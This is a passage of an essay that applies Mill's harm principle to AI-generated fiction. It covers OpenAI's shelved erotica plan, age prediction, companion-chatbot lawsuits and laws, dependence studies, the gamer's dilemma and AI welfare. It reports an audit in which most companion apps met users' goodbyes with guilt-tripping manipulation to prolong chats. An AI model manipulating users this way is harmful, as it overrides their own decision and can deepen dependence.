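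A business is free to take that kind of offense into account, but if it follows public disgust, it repeats the public's mistakes. A worried public relations department is unlikely to ask whether people have good reason to be offended, as Simester and von Hirsch would. If enough customers complained about love stories between men, protecting the company's reputation would be a reason to refuse those too.

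### When the model cannot know who is asking

A chatbot can't check a user's claim to be a novelist, whereas a human editor usually knows who the author is. The Model Spec mostly tells the model to assume good intentions, even though thieves will sometimes get advice meant to help shopkeepers prevent theft. It makes an exception for dangerous instructions, such as a detailed recipe for a drug or a bomb, which the model should withhold whatever reason the user gives.

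Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and to choose the response that would be best across the whole group. If a thousand people ask how a fictional poisoner hides his crime, nearly all of them are curious or writing a book. The answer can describe the poisoner's nerves and lies in full but leave the dose vague, which takes very little away from the novel because readers don't check the dose.

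This is a good reason to refuse some fiction, and it is based on harm rather than distaste. But it applies only to text that would help someone commit a crime. A description of a man dying in agony doesn't show anyone how to kill, so it makes no difference whether the user is a novelist or a sadist. A company that refuses to produce the description because it cannot check the user's purpose would need to explain what harm a user with a bad purpose could do with it.

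Uncertainty about age is more serious because the user may not be an adult who can consent. OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* puts teenagers' safety first, even where it conflicts with other goals. CDO Magazine reports that the models should avoid romantic role-play and first-person violent role-play with teenagers, even if the user calls it fiction. Mill could accept those limits. He could also accept some inconvenience to adults if a company can't tell them from children, just as he accepted that buyers of poison should give their names. But if the company can reliably identify adults, it no longer has this reason to refuse them.

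## OpenAI's abandoned plan to allow erotica

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would soon write erotica for adults who had verified their age. The company shelved the plan five months later without releasing anything, though no court or regulator had ordered it to. The feature would have offered only text, so it could not have repeated the Grok scandal. Altman defended the plan with the harm principle, but most of the objections that led OpenAI to drop it were not based on that principle.

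### "Treat adult users like adults"

OpenAI had been hinting at a change since May 2024. In a comment in the first Model Spec, it said it was exploring whether it could "responsibly provide" not-safe-for-work content in age-appropriate contexts (Brown, 2024). After newspapers reported that OpenAI was considering pornography, a spokesperson told Quartz that the company had "no intention to create AI-generated pornography". In a later version of the Spec, OpenAI said many users and developers wanted a "grown-up mode", according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI updated model spec today are we getting NSFW ChatGPT?*, a thread on the company's forum. That mode would have allowed erotica and gore but not sexual deepfakes.

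In August 2025 Altman seemed to be against allowing erotica. He told an interviewer he was proud that OpenAI had not given ChatGPT a "sex bot avatar", his example of something that would increase revenue but conflict with the company's long-term goal. *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) contrasts this with what Altman wrote two months later.

On 14 October Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could relax most of its restrictions. Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025) reported that the company would allow "erotica for verified adults" from about December. Earlier that day OpenAI had introduced an *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* to advise it on healthy uses of its products.

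After a day of criticism, Altman explained the plan in a post reproduced in The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Scrambles to Clear Up His ChatGPT Porn Post* (2025), writing that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world". He said the company would still forbid things that "cause harm to others" and would treat users in a mental health crisis differently from other users. He compared this approach to film ratings.

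Mill would have agreed with most of this. Altman made harm to others the limit, declined to enforce morality, and allowed an exception for people whose judgment is impaired. He also promised to help users achieve their long-term goals "without being paternalistic", which is harder than it sounds. A man may want an erotic conversation tonight but also want to be married within two years. ChatGPT can help him spend less time on erotic conversations without being paternalistic if he asks it to, but not if it decides for him that marriage matters more.

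### Delays, then an indefinite hold

December passed without a launch, and an OpenAI executive said to expect one in the first quarter of 2026, according to Android Authority (2026). In January the company briefed its new council, whose members unanimously opposed the plan. They argued that erotica could make users emotionally dependent and that minors would find a way to access it. One member, referring to users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The company told the council it intended to go ahead anyway. The Wall Street Journal reported this account, which The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* summarises.

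The executive in charge of product policy left around the same time, soon after raising concerns about the plan. According to TechRadar, OpenAI says her departure was unrelated to those concerns.

In early March OpenAI postponed the launch again, this time to work on things that mattered to more users. eWeek's *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ Yet Again* (2026) reports that the company told Axios it still believed in treating adults like adults but that "getting the experience right will take more time". Later that month it confirmed to the Financial Times that the feature was on hold indefinitely. According to Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* (2026), it said there was not yet enough "empirical evidence" about the effects of erotic chats and attachment to AI, and that it wanted to do long-term research before deciding. In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar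 opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that there was still no launch date, and OpenAI does not seem to have announced one since.

### What the objections were about

Several groups opposed the plan for very different reasons. The last column of the table applies the fourth question, whether each objection would remain if every user were a consenting adult.

| Objection | Who raised it | Kind of reason | Does it remain if all users are adults? |
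|---|---|---|---|
| Minors would get in | Advisers and outside critics | Harm to children | No |
| Users would become dependent or use it compulsively | Advisers and staff | Paternalism | Yes |
| It would replace friends and partners | Staff | Paternalism, perhaps mixed with a moral ideal | Yes |
| The models also wrote about incest and bestiality | People familiar with the project | Morality and legal exposure | Yes |
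| It could hurt OpenAI's reputation for little profit | Investors | Business, and other people's offense | Yes |
| It was a distraction from coding tools and other core products | Management | Business | Yes |

None of the reported objections was that adults who used the feature would hurt other adults. Only the objection in the first row concerns harm to others, and those others were never meant to use the product. OpenAI could therefore worry about minors without abandoning its stated principle, but worrying about dependent adults meant abandoning or at least suspending it.

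The staff's objection could be paternalist or moral. A senior employee who resigned over the plan told the Financial Times that AI "shouldn't replace your friends or your family". His objection was paternalist if he meant that people who rely on a chatbot end up lonely, since that is a prediction about their welfare. But if he would say the same of someone who happily prefers ChatGPT to dating and never regrets it, he was describing how people ought to live, which Feinberg would call moralistic.

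Incest and bestiality raise a different problem. Engineers found it hard to get models that had learned to avoid sex to write about it, and training the models on sexual content led them to write about illegal acts too. OpenAI could reasonably fear obscenity law, or simply not want its product to write such stories, but neither reason has much to do with the user's welfare.

The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside", and suggests that this may have been the decisive objection. It would presumably have been weaker if the upside had been large. The Wall Street Journal reported that Altman had expected erotica to increase growth and revenue, so he and the investors may have disagreed partly about how much money it would make. *OpenAI shelves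 plans for erotic chatbot* (2026), an AFP report, also mentions the condemnation of Grok's images of undressed people, which gave investors a recent example of the possible damage.

We can't tell from outside which objection led OpenAI to abandon the plan. In its public statement, OpenAI mentioned research and priorities, while newspapers learned of complaints by staff and investors mostly from unnamed people. A company with several reasons to drop a product doesn't have to rank them, and will naturally emphasise the ones that sound best.

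### Why Mill exempted children

Mill meant his principle only for people "in the maturity of their faculties". Children, he wrote, "must be protected against their own actions as well as against external injury". He valued liberty largely because people can learn from argument and from the results of their own choices, and he thought children could not yet do this well enough. He also thought society had little excuse for treating adults as children, since it had their whole childhood to educate them. The exemption therefore allows society to protect a fifteen-year-old from a seductive chatbot until she comes of age.

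OpenAI has to guess which users are adults. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), its age prediction system uses the age a person gives, how long the account has existed, when the person is active and how they use ChatGPT. When the system is unsure, it is supposed to treat the user as a minor. An adult misclassified as a minor can send a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says that Persona deletes these within seven days and that OpenAI never receives them.

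At one point the system mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time, according to the Wall Street Journal. With around 100 million users under eighteen each week, that would be about 12 million young people. The Financial Times later put the error rate above 10%, though accounts of its story don't make clear whether this covers only minors taken for adults or all mistakes. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, OpenAI replied that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof.

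An age-prediction system can mistake fewer teenagers for adults by mistaking more adults for teenagers. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 accounts belong to teenagers. On a lenient setting, the system might take 12 of the teenagers for adults and 30 of the 900 adults for teenagers. On a strict setting, it might let only four teenagers through but misjudge 150 adults. A misjudged adult will notice and can correct the mistake in a few minutes, whereas a teenager who is let through has no reason to complain. Mill's exemption for children therefore supports the strict setting, as long as correcting the mistake really is that easy for adults.

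There is also a case for a stricter check than guessing users' ages. Altman had promised erotica for *verified* adults, and OpenAI could have required a document from everyone who wanted it. A few teenagers would have borrowed a parent's account, but the 12% figure would no longer have mattered much. American law allows this kind of check. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to verify their visitors' ages, despite the burden on adults. Some adults would be unwilling to show their passport before reading erotica, even to a company that promised to delete the copy. Their complaint would be fair, but smaller than that of adults who can't have the product at all.

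So the danger to minors was a good reason not to launch in December with the system OpenAI had. It is a weaker reason for shelving the idea indefinitely, unless the company thinks no acceptable age check would work.

### Character.AI and the laws on companions

OpenAI's critics could already point to Character.AI, where people talk to characters that other users designed, as a warning. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company in Florida over the suicide of her fourteen-year-old son, who had spent months talking to a character based on a figure from *Game of Thrones*. Her complaint described sexual conversations and a deep emotional attachment. The company argued that free-speech law protected the chatbot's words. In May 2025 the judge let most of the case go ahead and said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the words were speech.

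Other families sued in Texas, Colorado and New York. In January 2026 Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and several others on undisclosed terms. No jury decided whether the chatbot had caused a death, and no higher court ruled on whether its output counts as speech. By then Character.AI had stopped letting users under 18 have open-ended conversations with its characters. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, had called for minors to stay off such services in *AI Companions Decoded* (2025).

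California's governor signed a law on companion chatbots on 13 October 2025, the day before Altman's announcement. As signed, it requires a company to tell users they are talking to a machine if they might reasonably think otherwise, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If the company knows a user is a minor, it must also remind the user to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit pictures or telling the user to engage in sexual conduct. Anyone injured by a violation can sue. The governor vetoed a stricter bill that he feared would keep minors from using chatbots altogether.

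The California law leaves adults free to have an erotic companion. Its protections for minors apply only when the company *knows* that the user is a minor, which gives a careless company some reason not to find out. New York's law on companions, in force since November 2025, avoids that problem by requiring companies to remind all users periodically that the companion isn't human. This is very mild paternalism, since adults can ignore the reminder.

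OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT for teenagers on 18 August 2026. It blocks romantic and sexual role-play, and according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), it should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. The company says it applies this version to anyone its system judges to be under 18 and anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17.

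Common Sense Media tested the product with more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after. It reports in *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) that ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play but still talked like a friend to teenagers who treated it like a person. Accounts registered to nineteen-year-olds never moved to the teen version during many days of testing, even when the tester claimed to be 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged this. In *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Dupré, 2026), Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media says that the new version "isn't actually acting that differently" from the old one.

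OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of tests, which makes the comparison before and after launch less reliable. The results after launch still suggest that OpenAI can stop a chatbot from talking about sex much more easily than it can stop a lonely fifteen-year-old from treating the chatbot as a friend.

### What studies of dependence have measured

The paternalist argument requires evidence that erotic chats would harm the adults who choose them. OpenAI's position in March was that nobody had enough evidence to say whether they would. The best studies of chatbots and dependence are experiments that last a few weeks.

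*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, 2025), whose co-authors include OpenAI staff, describes the largest of these studies. Over four weeks, 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, depended on it more and socialized less with other people, whichever combination they were assigned.

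However, the researchers did not assign the amount of daily use, so the study can't show whether heavy use makes people lonely or lonely people use chatbots more. It also had no comparison group that used no chatbot. The effects of conversation topics are better evidence, because the researchers assigned topics at random. Compared with open-ended conversations, personal ones made people slightly lonelier but tended to make them less dependent. Among heavy users, non-personal conversations were associated with greater dependence. If intimacy were the main source of dependence, one would expect the reverse. But the experiment did not test sexual conversations, which are different from personal ones.

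*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika, a popular companion app, or to play word games, for ten minutes a day over three weeks. On average, the chatbot made no significant difference to people's social lives or relationships. The more people wanted company, the more human they tended to find the chatbot, and those who found it more human reported larger effects on their relationships. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes that in a follow-up four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming than Replika.

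That is reassuring about ordinary use, but ten minutes a day is far less than the use that worried OpenAI's advisers. The participants were also assigned a companion instead of seeking one out. And the trial was too small to detect rare harms. If a companion seriously harmed one user in 200, a trial with about ninety chatbot users would probably not include anyone who was harmed. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so even a much rarer harm would affect many people.

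These experiments therefore neither confirm nor refute the advisers' fear, but they do suggest that any danger would come from heavy use and from how human the chatbot seems. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) similarly attributes attachment to qualities that don't depend on sex. People become attached to a partner who seems safe and reliable, and a chatbot is available at any hour, costs little and never seems annoyed or judgmental.

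Some companies also make it hard for users to end a conversation. An audit described in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* found that five of six companion apps responded to users' goodbyes with manipulation, such as making them feel guilty or suggesting that they would miss something. These tactics kept people talking for longer. A soft paternalist can object to this while fully accepting the user's right to run his own life, because the user had decided to stop and the app manipulated him into continuing.

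### Would a ban on erotica prevent attachment?

The suicides the adviser had in mind followed attachments to ordinary ChatGPT, which did not offer erotica. In a counselling business's 2025 survey of 1,012 American adults, nearly one in three said they had had an intimate or romantic relationship with a chatbot. The true figure may well be lower, but people are plainly forming these relationships without an adult mode. Many of the Chinese users who lost their AI boyfriends in July would recognise such attachments, whether or not their own had involved sex.

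Altman announced in October that OpenAI would allow erotica and would also let ChatGPT behave like a friend, and in a very "human-like" way, if the user wanted that. The evidence on dependence gives more reason to worry about the friend-like behavior than about the erotica. Yet when OpenAI postponed erotica in March, it said it would concentrate instead on other work, including improving ChatGPT's personality, personalizing it and making it more proactive. Those may be good features, but if OpenAI's main fear had been attachment, it would have been at least as careful about them as about erotica.

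Someone could reply that sex strengthens attachment, as it does between people, and gives users another reason to come back every evening. Staff also worried that users would want increasingly extreme content. The claim about attachment is plausible, and researchers could test it fairly directly, unlike the claim that abuse images lead to abuse. They could offer consenting adults the same companion with and without erotic conversation, and measure how dependent each group had become after several months. If the erotic version made users much more dependent, OpenAI would have a paternalist reason that its critics could check.

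Even then, the reason would apply to some erotica more than others. A woman who asks ChatGPT for an explicit short story about two invented strangers reads it and closes the window, as she would close a paperback. A man who has spent six months in a sexual relationship with one character, which remembers his birthday and asks about his day, is much closer to the situation the advisers described. OpenAI could have allowed explicit stories without allowing sexual relationships with characters. Instead it kept out both, though users can still have a nonsexual relationship that lasts just as long.

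Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, takes the paternalist side and asks why adults don't get the protections that OpenAI gives to teenagers. He argues that if the company knows how to make a chatbot that doesn't imply it has feelings, it is choosing to leave adults with the more harmful one. A liberal would answer that some adults want a chatbot that talks like a friend, and that the choice is theirs. But OpenAI could make the less friendly personality the default and let adults switch it off after a plain warning about dependence, just as Mill would warn people about a risky bridge and then let them cross it.

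OpenAI's refusal to allow erotica is far from a ban, since adults can already buy erotic chatbots from smaller firms. This should worry a paternalist, because the users most likely to become dependent may move to an app that pleads with them not to log off. If they do, OpenAI's refusal will have protected its reputation but left them worse off.

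## Cruelty to invented characters: games, robots and chatbots

The people who objected to erotica in ChatGPT mostly worried about its users. Suppose a man spends his evenings tormenting a prisoner he has invented. A chatbot plays the prisoner, who weeps and begs him to stop. The man is an adult, the prisoner resembles no real person, and no one else reads the conversation. The man is kind to everyone he meets. Many people would find this disturbing, probably more so than if he had read the same scenes in a novel. Yet after the four questions, the only remaining reasons to stop him are legal moralism and hard paternalism, unless somebody can show that the prisoner has interests of his own.

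### The gamer's dilemma

Video-game players kill computer-controlled characters by the hundred, and if anyone objects, they answer that nobody got hurt. Luck (2009), in *The gamer’s dilemma*, pointed out that this answer would also excuse a game in which the player sexually abuses a child character, which most of the same players would condemn. According to a summary from IEET, a technology-ethics institute, Luck assumed that a computer controls the victim and that the player is a competent adult. *The video gamer’s dilemmas* (2022) sets out the problem as three claims that are each plausible but can't all be true:

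- Murder in a video game is morally permissible.
- Child abuse in a video game is not.
- There is no morally relevant difference between them.

Anyone who wants to be consistent has to give up one of these claims, but the dilemma leaves open which one. She could decide that games depicting abuse are harmless, or that she ought to feel worse about murders in games. Most philosophers have instead looked for a moral difference between the two.

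One possible difference from murder games is that abuse games make players more likely to abuse children. The evidence on abuse images is too weak to show this, and one would also have to show that murder games are safer. The comparison also depends on whether one counts the risk per player or the total number of victims. If a shooting game turned one player in ten million into a murderer, and a hundred million people played it, it would create ten murderers. An abuse game with a thousand players would have to turn one in a hundred of them into an abuser to create as many abusers. A legislator who cared only about the number of victims might therefore worry more about the shooting game.

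A more promising difference is in what the player enjoys. Someone who shoots a guard usually wants to get through the door behind him, while someone who seeks out an abuse game presumably wants the abuse. Luck replies that some players enjoy the killing for its own sake, and that a game could make abuse only a means to another goal. The reply works, but it suggests that the player's enjoyment of the victim's suffering matters, rather than which crime the game depicts. The man with the prisoner does badly on this test, because his cruelty serves no other goal.

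In *A new solution to the gamer's dilemma* (2015), Ali argues that the answer depends on the kind of game. Both acts may be permissible if the player has to follow a story, but both may be wrong if he is free to do what he likes in a simulated world. Chatbots are closer to the second kind of game because they give users about as much freedom as any simulation could.

### Equality and social meaning

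The philosopher Neil Levy, responding to the Supreme Court's 2002 decision on virtual images, argued that sexual images of invented children make inequality erotic, which damages women's efforts to achieve sexual equality. Canadian courts heard a similar argument about pornography, and it was weakest for material that nobody else sees. Stephanie Patridge, another philosopher, objects that Levy's argument is about the wrong people, because most of us are disturbed by how an abuse game treats a child, not by its side effects on women.

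Patridge argues instead that some depictions have an "incorrigible social meaning", one that no reasonable person in the society where they appear could deny. Danaher, in *Robotic Rape and Robotic Child Sexual Abuse*, illustrates Patridge's argument with a game that draws a Black character as an ape. The image is racist whatever the player thinks of it, and a player who laughs at it shows insensitivity to racism. Likewise, a player who enjoys a game that rewards rape either desires real rape or doesn't understand what such a scene means in a society that often makes excuses for rape. Most murders in games have no comparable meaning.

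This argument explains a good deal, but it doesn't neatly separate murder from sexual abuse because, as Danaher points out, a game about lynching would also have a racist meaning. It may even fit child abuse less well than rape, since Patridge thinks that accepted social norms do not favour treating children sexually. The argument also shows only that the player is insensitive, and few of us would want the state to act against the many people who laugh at cruel jokes in private.

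### Is the difference real?

In *Is it distinctively wrong to simulate doing wrong?*, John Tillson rejects the first of the three claims, arguing that virtual murder is wrong too. He suggests that people accept it because they have seen so much simulated violence that they no longer notice anything wrong.

Hemmingsen's *Framing the Gamer's Dilemma* (2024) collects other explanations of why virtual murder and virtual child abuse feel so different. Most players can understand rage, greed and revenge as motives, but not sexual desire for a child. Child abuse also provokes a disgust that murder usually doesn't. Audiences have enjoyed fictional murders for centuries, and Montefiore and Formosa suggest in *Crossing the fictional line* (2023) that cultural and media conventions account for part of the gap.

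Explaining why people have a feeling does not show that the feeling is mistaken. Evolution may explain why people fear snakes, but some snakes are still venomous. *Between death and suffering* defends the feeling by focusing on the player's disgust with himself. If it is fitting for him to feel disgusted with himself for playing, that is some reason to think he shouldn't play. A player who feels no such disgust will ask why he should, and answering him will probably require one of the earlier arguments.

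### What people say when researchers ask them

For years, philosophers mostly assumed that other people shared their reactions. Formosa, Montefiore and colleagues (2024), in *An empirical investigation of the Gamer’s Dilemma*, tested this by asking people to imagine committing either murder or molestation in a game, varying the victim's age and the game's realism. Participants judged the two acts differently, and realism affected their answers in most conditions, but the victim's age made no significant difference in most conditions. People therefore seem to react to sexual violence in general more than to the abuse of children in particular. According to Hemmingsen, participants considered both acts unacceptable and thought molestation was worse. If so, they would not have accepted the first of the three claims.

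Montefiore, Formosa and Polito (2024), in *Extending the Gamer’s Dilemma*, compared different media. They recruited 682 American adults who matched the population in age, sex and ethnicity. Each person read one scenario, in which a character called Casey murders or sexually assaults an adult stranger in a film, a novel, a video game or a choose-your-own-adventure book. Participants rated how acceptable it was to watch, read about or direct the act, from 1 (very unacceptable) to 7 (very acceptable).

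| Comparison | More acceptable | Less acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| The act | Murder: 4.14 | Sexual assault: 2.90 |
| Who controls Casey | The author, in films and novels: 4.30 | The participant, in games and choose-your-own-adventure books: 2.74 |
| The medium | Text: 3.66 | Pictures and sound: 3.39 |

The difference between murder and sexual assault appeared in every medium, but whether the participant controlled Casey made a slightly bigger difference. Even murder averaged just above the midpoint of the scale, and apparently fell below it when participants controlled Casey. That may be partly because the scenario was so unpleasant. The stranger screams and begs, which guards in shooting games rarely do.

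Participants thought wrongdoing more acceptable in novels than in films, but no more acceptable in choose-your-own-adventure books than in video games. Whether people read words or see pictures hardly seems to matter once they control the story. A chatbot story is text, but the user directs it, so people will probably judge it more like a game than a novel. This may be why the man with the prisoner seems worse than someone who reads about the same torments.

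When asked to explain their ratings, people who accepted the act mostly said that it was only fiction or that it hurt nobody. Those who objected gave a wider range of reasons, and many just said it was wrong or disgusting. Montefiore and colleagues suggest that some of them were "morally dumbfounded", meaning they held on to a judgment they couldn't support. But that doesn't make the judgment mistaken, since most people would also struggle to explain in a survey box why real murder is wrong.

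### Danaher's argument about robots

Danaher asks whether the law should ban robots built to simulate rape or child abuse, even if using them never affects how anyone treats human beings. He assumes that the robots themselves can't be harmed. He argues tentatively that the criminal law can properly cover some wrongful conduct that harms nobody else, and that using such a robot is conduct of this kind. If both premises are true, there is a case for a ban, though other considerations might outweigh it.

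Danaher borrows the first premise from two legal philosophers and considers only what follows if they are right. Steven Wall argues that a law that addresses people's well-being should also address their moral character, since a good life requires self-respect and self-respect requires good moral habits. Antony Duff thinks the law may condemn "public wrongs", meaning those that call for a response from the whole community.

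For the second premise, Danaher relies mainly on Patridge. He thinks her argument is stronger for robots than for games, because a robot's user acts with his own body rather than through a figure on a screen. Danaher also cites an experiment by Fiery Cushman and colleagues, who asked people to do things like smash a lifelike doll's head against a table. Participants found such acts very difficult, even though they knew the doll wasn't real. Danaher concludes that anyone who enjoys simulated abuse either lacks this natural resistance or has worked to overcome it.

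But overcoming it needn't make anyone worse. Actors in horror films get used to stabbing people with fake knives, and engineers get used to crashing cars with child-sized dummies inside. Danaher would reply that his users *enjoy* the simulated abuse, which is a fair distinction. But then it is the enjoyment that counts against them, and the experiment adds little.

Danaher also moves too quickly from the claim that an act reveals a bad character to the claim that it harms the person's character. Most of his argument supports only the first claim. If a man enjoys simulated cruelty, that may be good evidence that something is already wrong with him, but Wall's principle is about conduct that makes people worse. Punishing him on that evidence comes uncomfortably close to punishing him for having a bad character. Even if the robot does make him worse, Feinberg would call the ban moralistic paternalism.

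Danaher expects research on the robots' effects to be inconclusive, as research on pornography has been. He thinks this might strengthen the case against robots that simulate refusal, because the law can help teach men to take refusals seriously. He suggests the law might also require any sex robot to signal consent before use, but a robot that always does so seems a poor way to teach anyone about consent.

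In 2017, British prosecutors used an 1876 customs law against importing obscene goods to prosecute people who had ordered childlike sex dolls from abroad. Danaher discusses these cases in *How Should we Regulate Child Sex Robots* (2020), a summary of a later paper. Prosecutors said they were protecting children, but Danaher argues for a mild form of legal moralism. He says even liberals accept laws against desecrating corpses, which seem to forbid something deeply offensive that harms nobody.

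However, a corpse, unlike an invented child, used to be a person, who may have had wishes about how it was treated and may have left a family. To test whether people's objection to desecration is purely moralistic, we could ask about a man with no relatives who had willingly agreed, before he died, to have his corpse desecrated. Some people would still object, but I suspect the law against desecration would seem much less obviously right.

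Danaher calls the argument "quite a weak one". He says it would fail if the robots worked for offenders as methadone does for heroin addicts, a possibility the roboticist Ronald Arkin raised in 2014. Gordon and Nyholm report in *Kantianism and the Problem of Child Sex Robots* that Moen and Sterri go further, and think that a man who uses such a robot to avoid endangering children may be showing concern for them. In his first article, Danaher wanted researchers to study the robots' effect on offenders. By 2020 he doubted that they could ever settle the question and took that doubt as a reason for restriction, but as with abuse images, it also counts against a ban.

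### Does cruelty to lifelike things coarsen people?

Immanuel Kant thought we have no duties to animals themselves, but people who are cruel to animals may become cruel to other people. We therefore owe it to one another to treat animals decently. The robot ethicist Kate Darling has extended this reasoning to social robots, and it also applies to the prisoner. Unlike Danaher's argument, Kant's is about harm to others, so Mill could accept it if cruelty to invented characters did make people crueler to one another.

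Gordon and Nyholm conclude that Kant's ethics can't settle the matter. In Kant's terms a robot is a thing, and using a thing as a mere means violates no direct duty. It may violate an indirect duty, depending on how users later behave, which researchers would have to study.

Even for cruelty to animals, the evidence that it leads to violence against people is mixed. In 1999 Arnold Arluke and colleagues compared 153 people prosecuted for animal cruelty in Massachusetts with 153 of their neighbours. The animal abusers were about five times as likely to have a record of violent crime. But the violence came before the cruelty to animals about as often as after it, which suggests that the same people tend to do both, not that one leads to the other.

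Research on violent games has found small effects on aggression or none. Andrew Przybylski and Netta Weinstein surveyed 1,004 British teenagers and their carers in 2019 and found no link between playing violent games and aggressive behaviour. But games are an imperfect guide to cruelty, because most of the characters that players shoot are shooting at them. The man with the prisoner is practising something closer to real cruelty, because he finds out what hurts someone and then says it. However, actors who play torturers on stage every night do not seem to become dangerous to their families.

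Researchers could test the coarsening argument by randomly assigning adults to torment a chatbot character or have an ordinary conversation with it, then watching how each group treated a stranger who made an irritating mistake. An effect that lasted only an hour would not justify a law, but it would give the argument some direct support.

### Could anyone harm the prisoner?

So far the prisoner has been treated as a thing without moral status. Danaher notes that if a robot did have moral status, the case for criminalisation would be "much more straightforward". The harm principle would then cover what the man does at home, and his consent would be irrelevant, just as a dog owner's is when he beats his dog.

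On Feinberg's definition, only something with interests can be harmed. In a 1974 essay he argued that mere things have no interests because they have no wishes, drives or aims of their own. Rust is bad for a car only in that it is bad for whoever wants to drive it. The question is whether an AI system, like a car, lacks interests.

In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argue that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon have interests, because they might be conscious or be agents in a strong enough sense. Several scientific theories tie consciousness to ways of processing information that engineers could build into a computer. Some philosophers think that having goals, and planning and reasoning about them, would matter morally even without consciousness. Long, Sebo and colleagues don't claim that any existing system meets either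 condition. They recommend that companies acknowledge the issue, assess their systems for signs of consciousness and agency, and prepare policies for treating those systems appropriately.

The strongest reason to doubt that a chatbot's pleas show real suffering is that language models learn from human writing, which is full of people describing pain and pleading for their lives. A model would learn to produce such pleas whether or not it felt anything. The neuroscientist Anil Seth also argues that consciousness probably depends on being alive. If so, no program running on ordinary chips will be conscious. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, warned in August 2025 that systems that only seem conscious will lead people to campaign for AI rights, and argued that companies should avoid building such systems.

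Seth may be right that consciousness requires life, but nobody has shown it. Suleyman warns about the harm of taking a machine's apparent suffering too seriously, but ignoring real suffering would also be harmful. Idaho and Utah have passed laws denying AI legal personhood, but these don't settle the moral question, since the law protects animals from cruelty even though they aren't legal persons either.

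### The model and the character

Even if an AI system did have interests, they might differ from those of the prisoner it portrays. A novelist may be happy while writing a scene in which a torture victim screams. Murray Shanahan and colleagues argued in 2023 that a chatbot's conversation is best understood as role play, in which the model produces what a certain character would say. On that view, the prisoner's screams are part of the plot, and they are no better evidence that the model is suffering than the torture scene is evidence that the novelist is.

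Playing a victim might still be bad for the model. Some actors find it distressing, and a model with interests might conceivably be similar. But what is bad for the model need not match what is bad for the character. A model might be averse to playing a cheerful torturer but not to playing his victim. We would therefore need evidence about the model itself, because the script would be a poor guide to what harms it.

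### Anthropic lets its models end conversations

In August 2025 Anthropic gave two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the ability to end conversations in its consumer chat app. The company said it was highly uncertain whether its models had any moral status, but wanted to take easy precautions "in case such welfare is possible". In tests before release, Opus 4 tended to avoid harmful tasks and showed what Anthropic called apparent distress when users kept making harmful requests, such as for sexual content involving minors or help with large-scale violence. In simulations where it could end such conversations, it often did.

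Claude is supposed to end a conversation only if the user asks it to, or as a last resort after several attempts to redirect the user have failed. It should not end a conversation when someone may be about to hurt themselves or another person. The user can still start a new conversation immediately, or edit an earlier message and continue from there.

The tests are weak evidence that Claude has interests. Anthropic trains it to refuse harmful requests, so we would expect it to avoid them even if it had no inner life. But Anthropic didn't claim to have shown that it has one. Ending a chat as a precaution barely inconveniences users, so a small chance of harm can justify it, though the same chance could hardly justify sending someone to prison.

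It is hard to treat a chatbot kindly without knowing what it is. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman objected that Anthropic might be protecting the wrong thing. If whatever has interests exists only within a single conversation, ending the conversation may be closer to letting it die than to letting it leave.

Anthropic went further in November 2025, when it promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, and to interview models about their preferences before retiring them. The constitution it published in January 2026 says that Claude can also end abusive conversations in Anthropic's coding tool, and should feel free to set boundaries with people who insult or abuse it. In the same document, Anthropic apologises to any models it may already have wronged.

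None of this rules out dark fiction. A user who politely asks for a sad prison scene is not abusing Claude, however much the prisoner suffers, but one who insults Claude itself for an hour may be.

### When a scream is evidence

In 2006 Mel Slater and colleagues asked volunteers to give electric shocks to a virtual woman whenever she answered a question wrongly. The volunteers all knew she was a computer program and the shocks were fake. Those who could see and hear her protest became stressed, and some stopped early. Those who communicated with her only by text gave her every shock. Seeing and hearing her changed how people felt about shocking her, even though there was nobody to hurt in either version.

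A dog's yelp, by contrast, is good evidence that the dog is in pain, because dogs have nervous systems much like ours and nobody trained them on recordings of other animals in pain. If an engineer gives the prisoner a trembling voice and a tear-stained face, the man may feel crueller and other people will think worse of him, but none of them has any new reason to believe that the prisoner can suffer.

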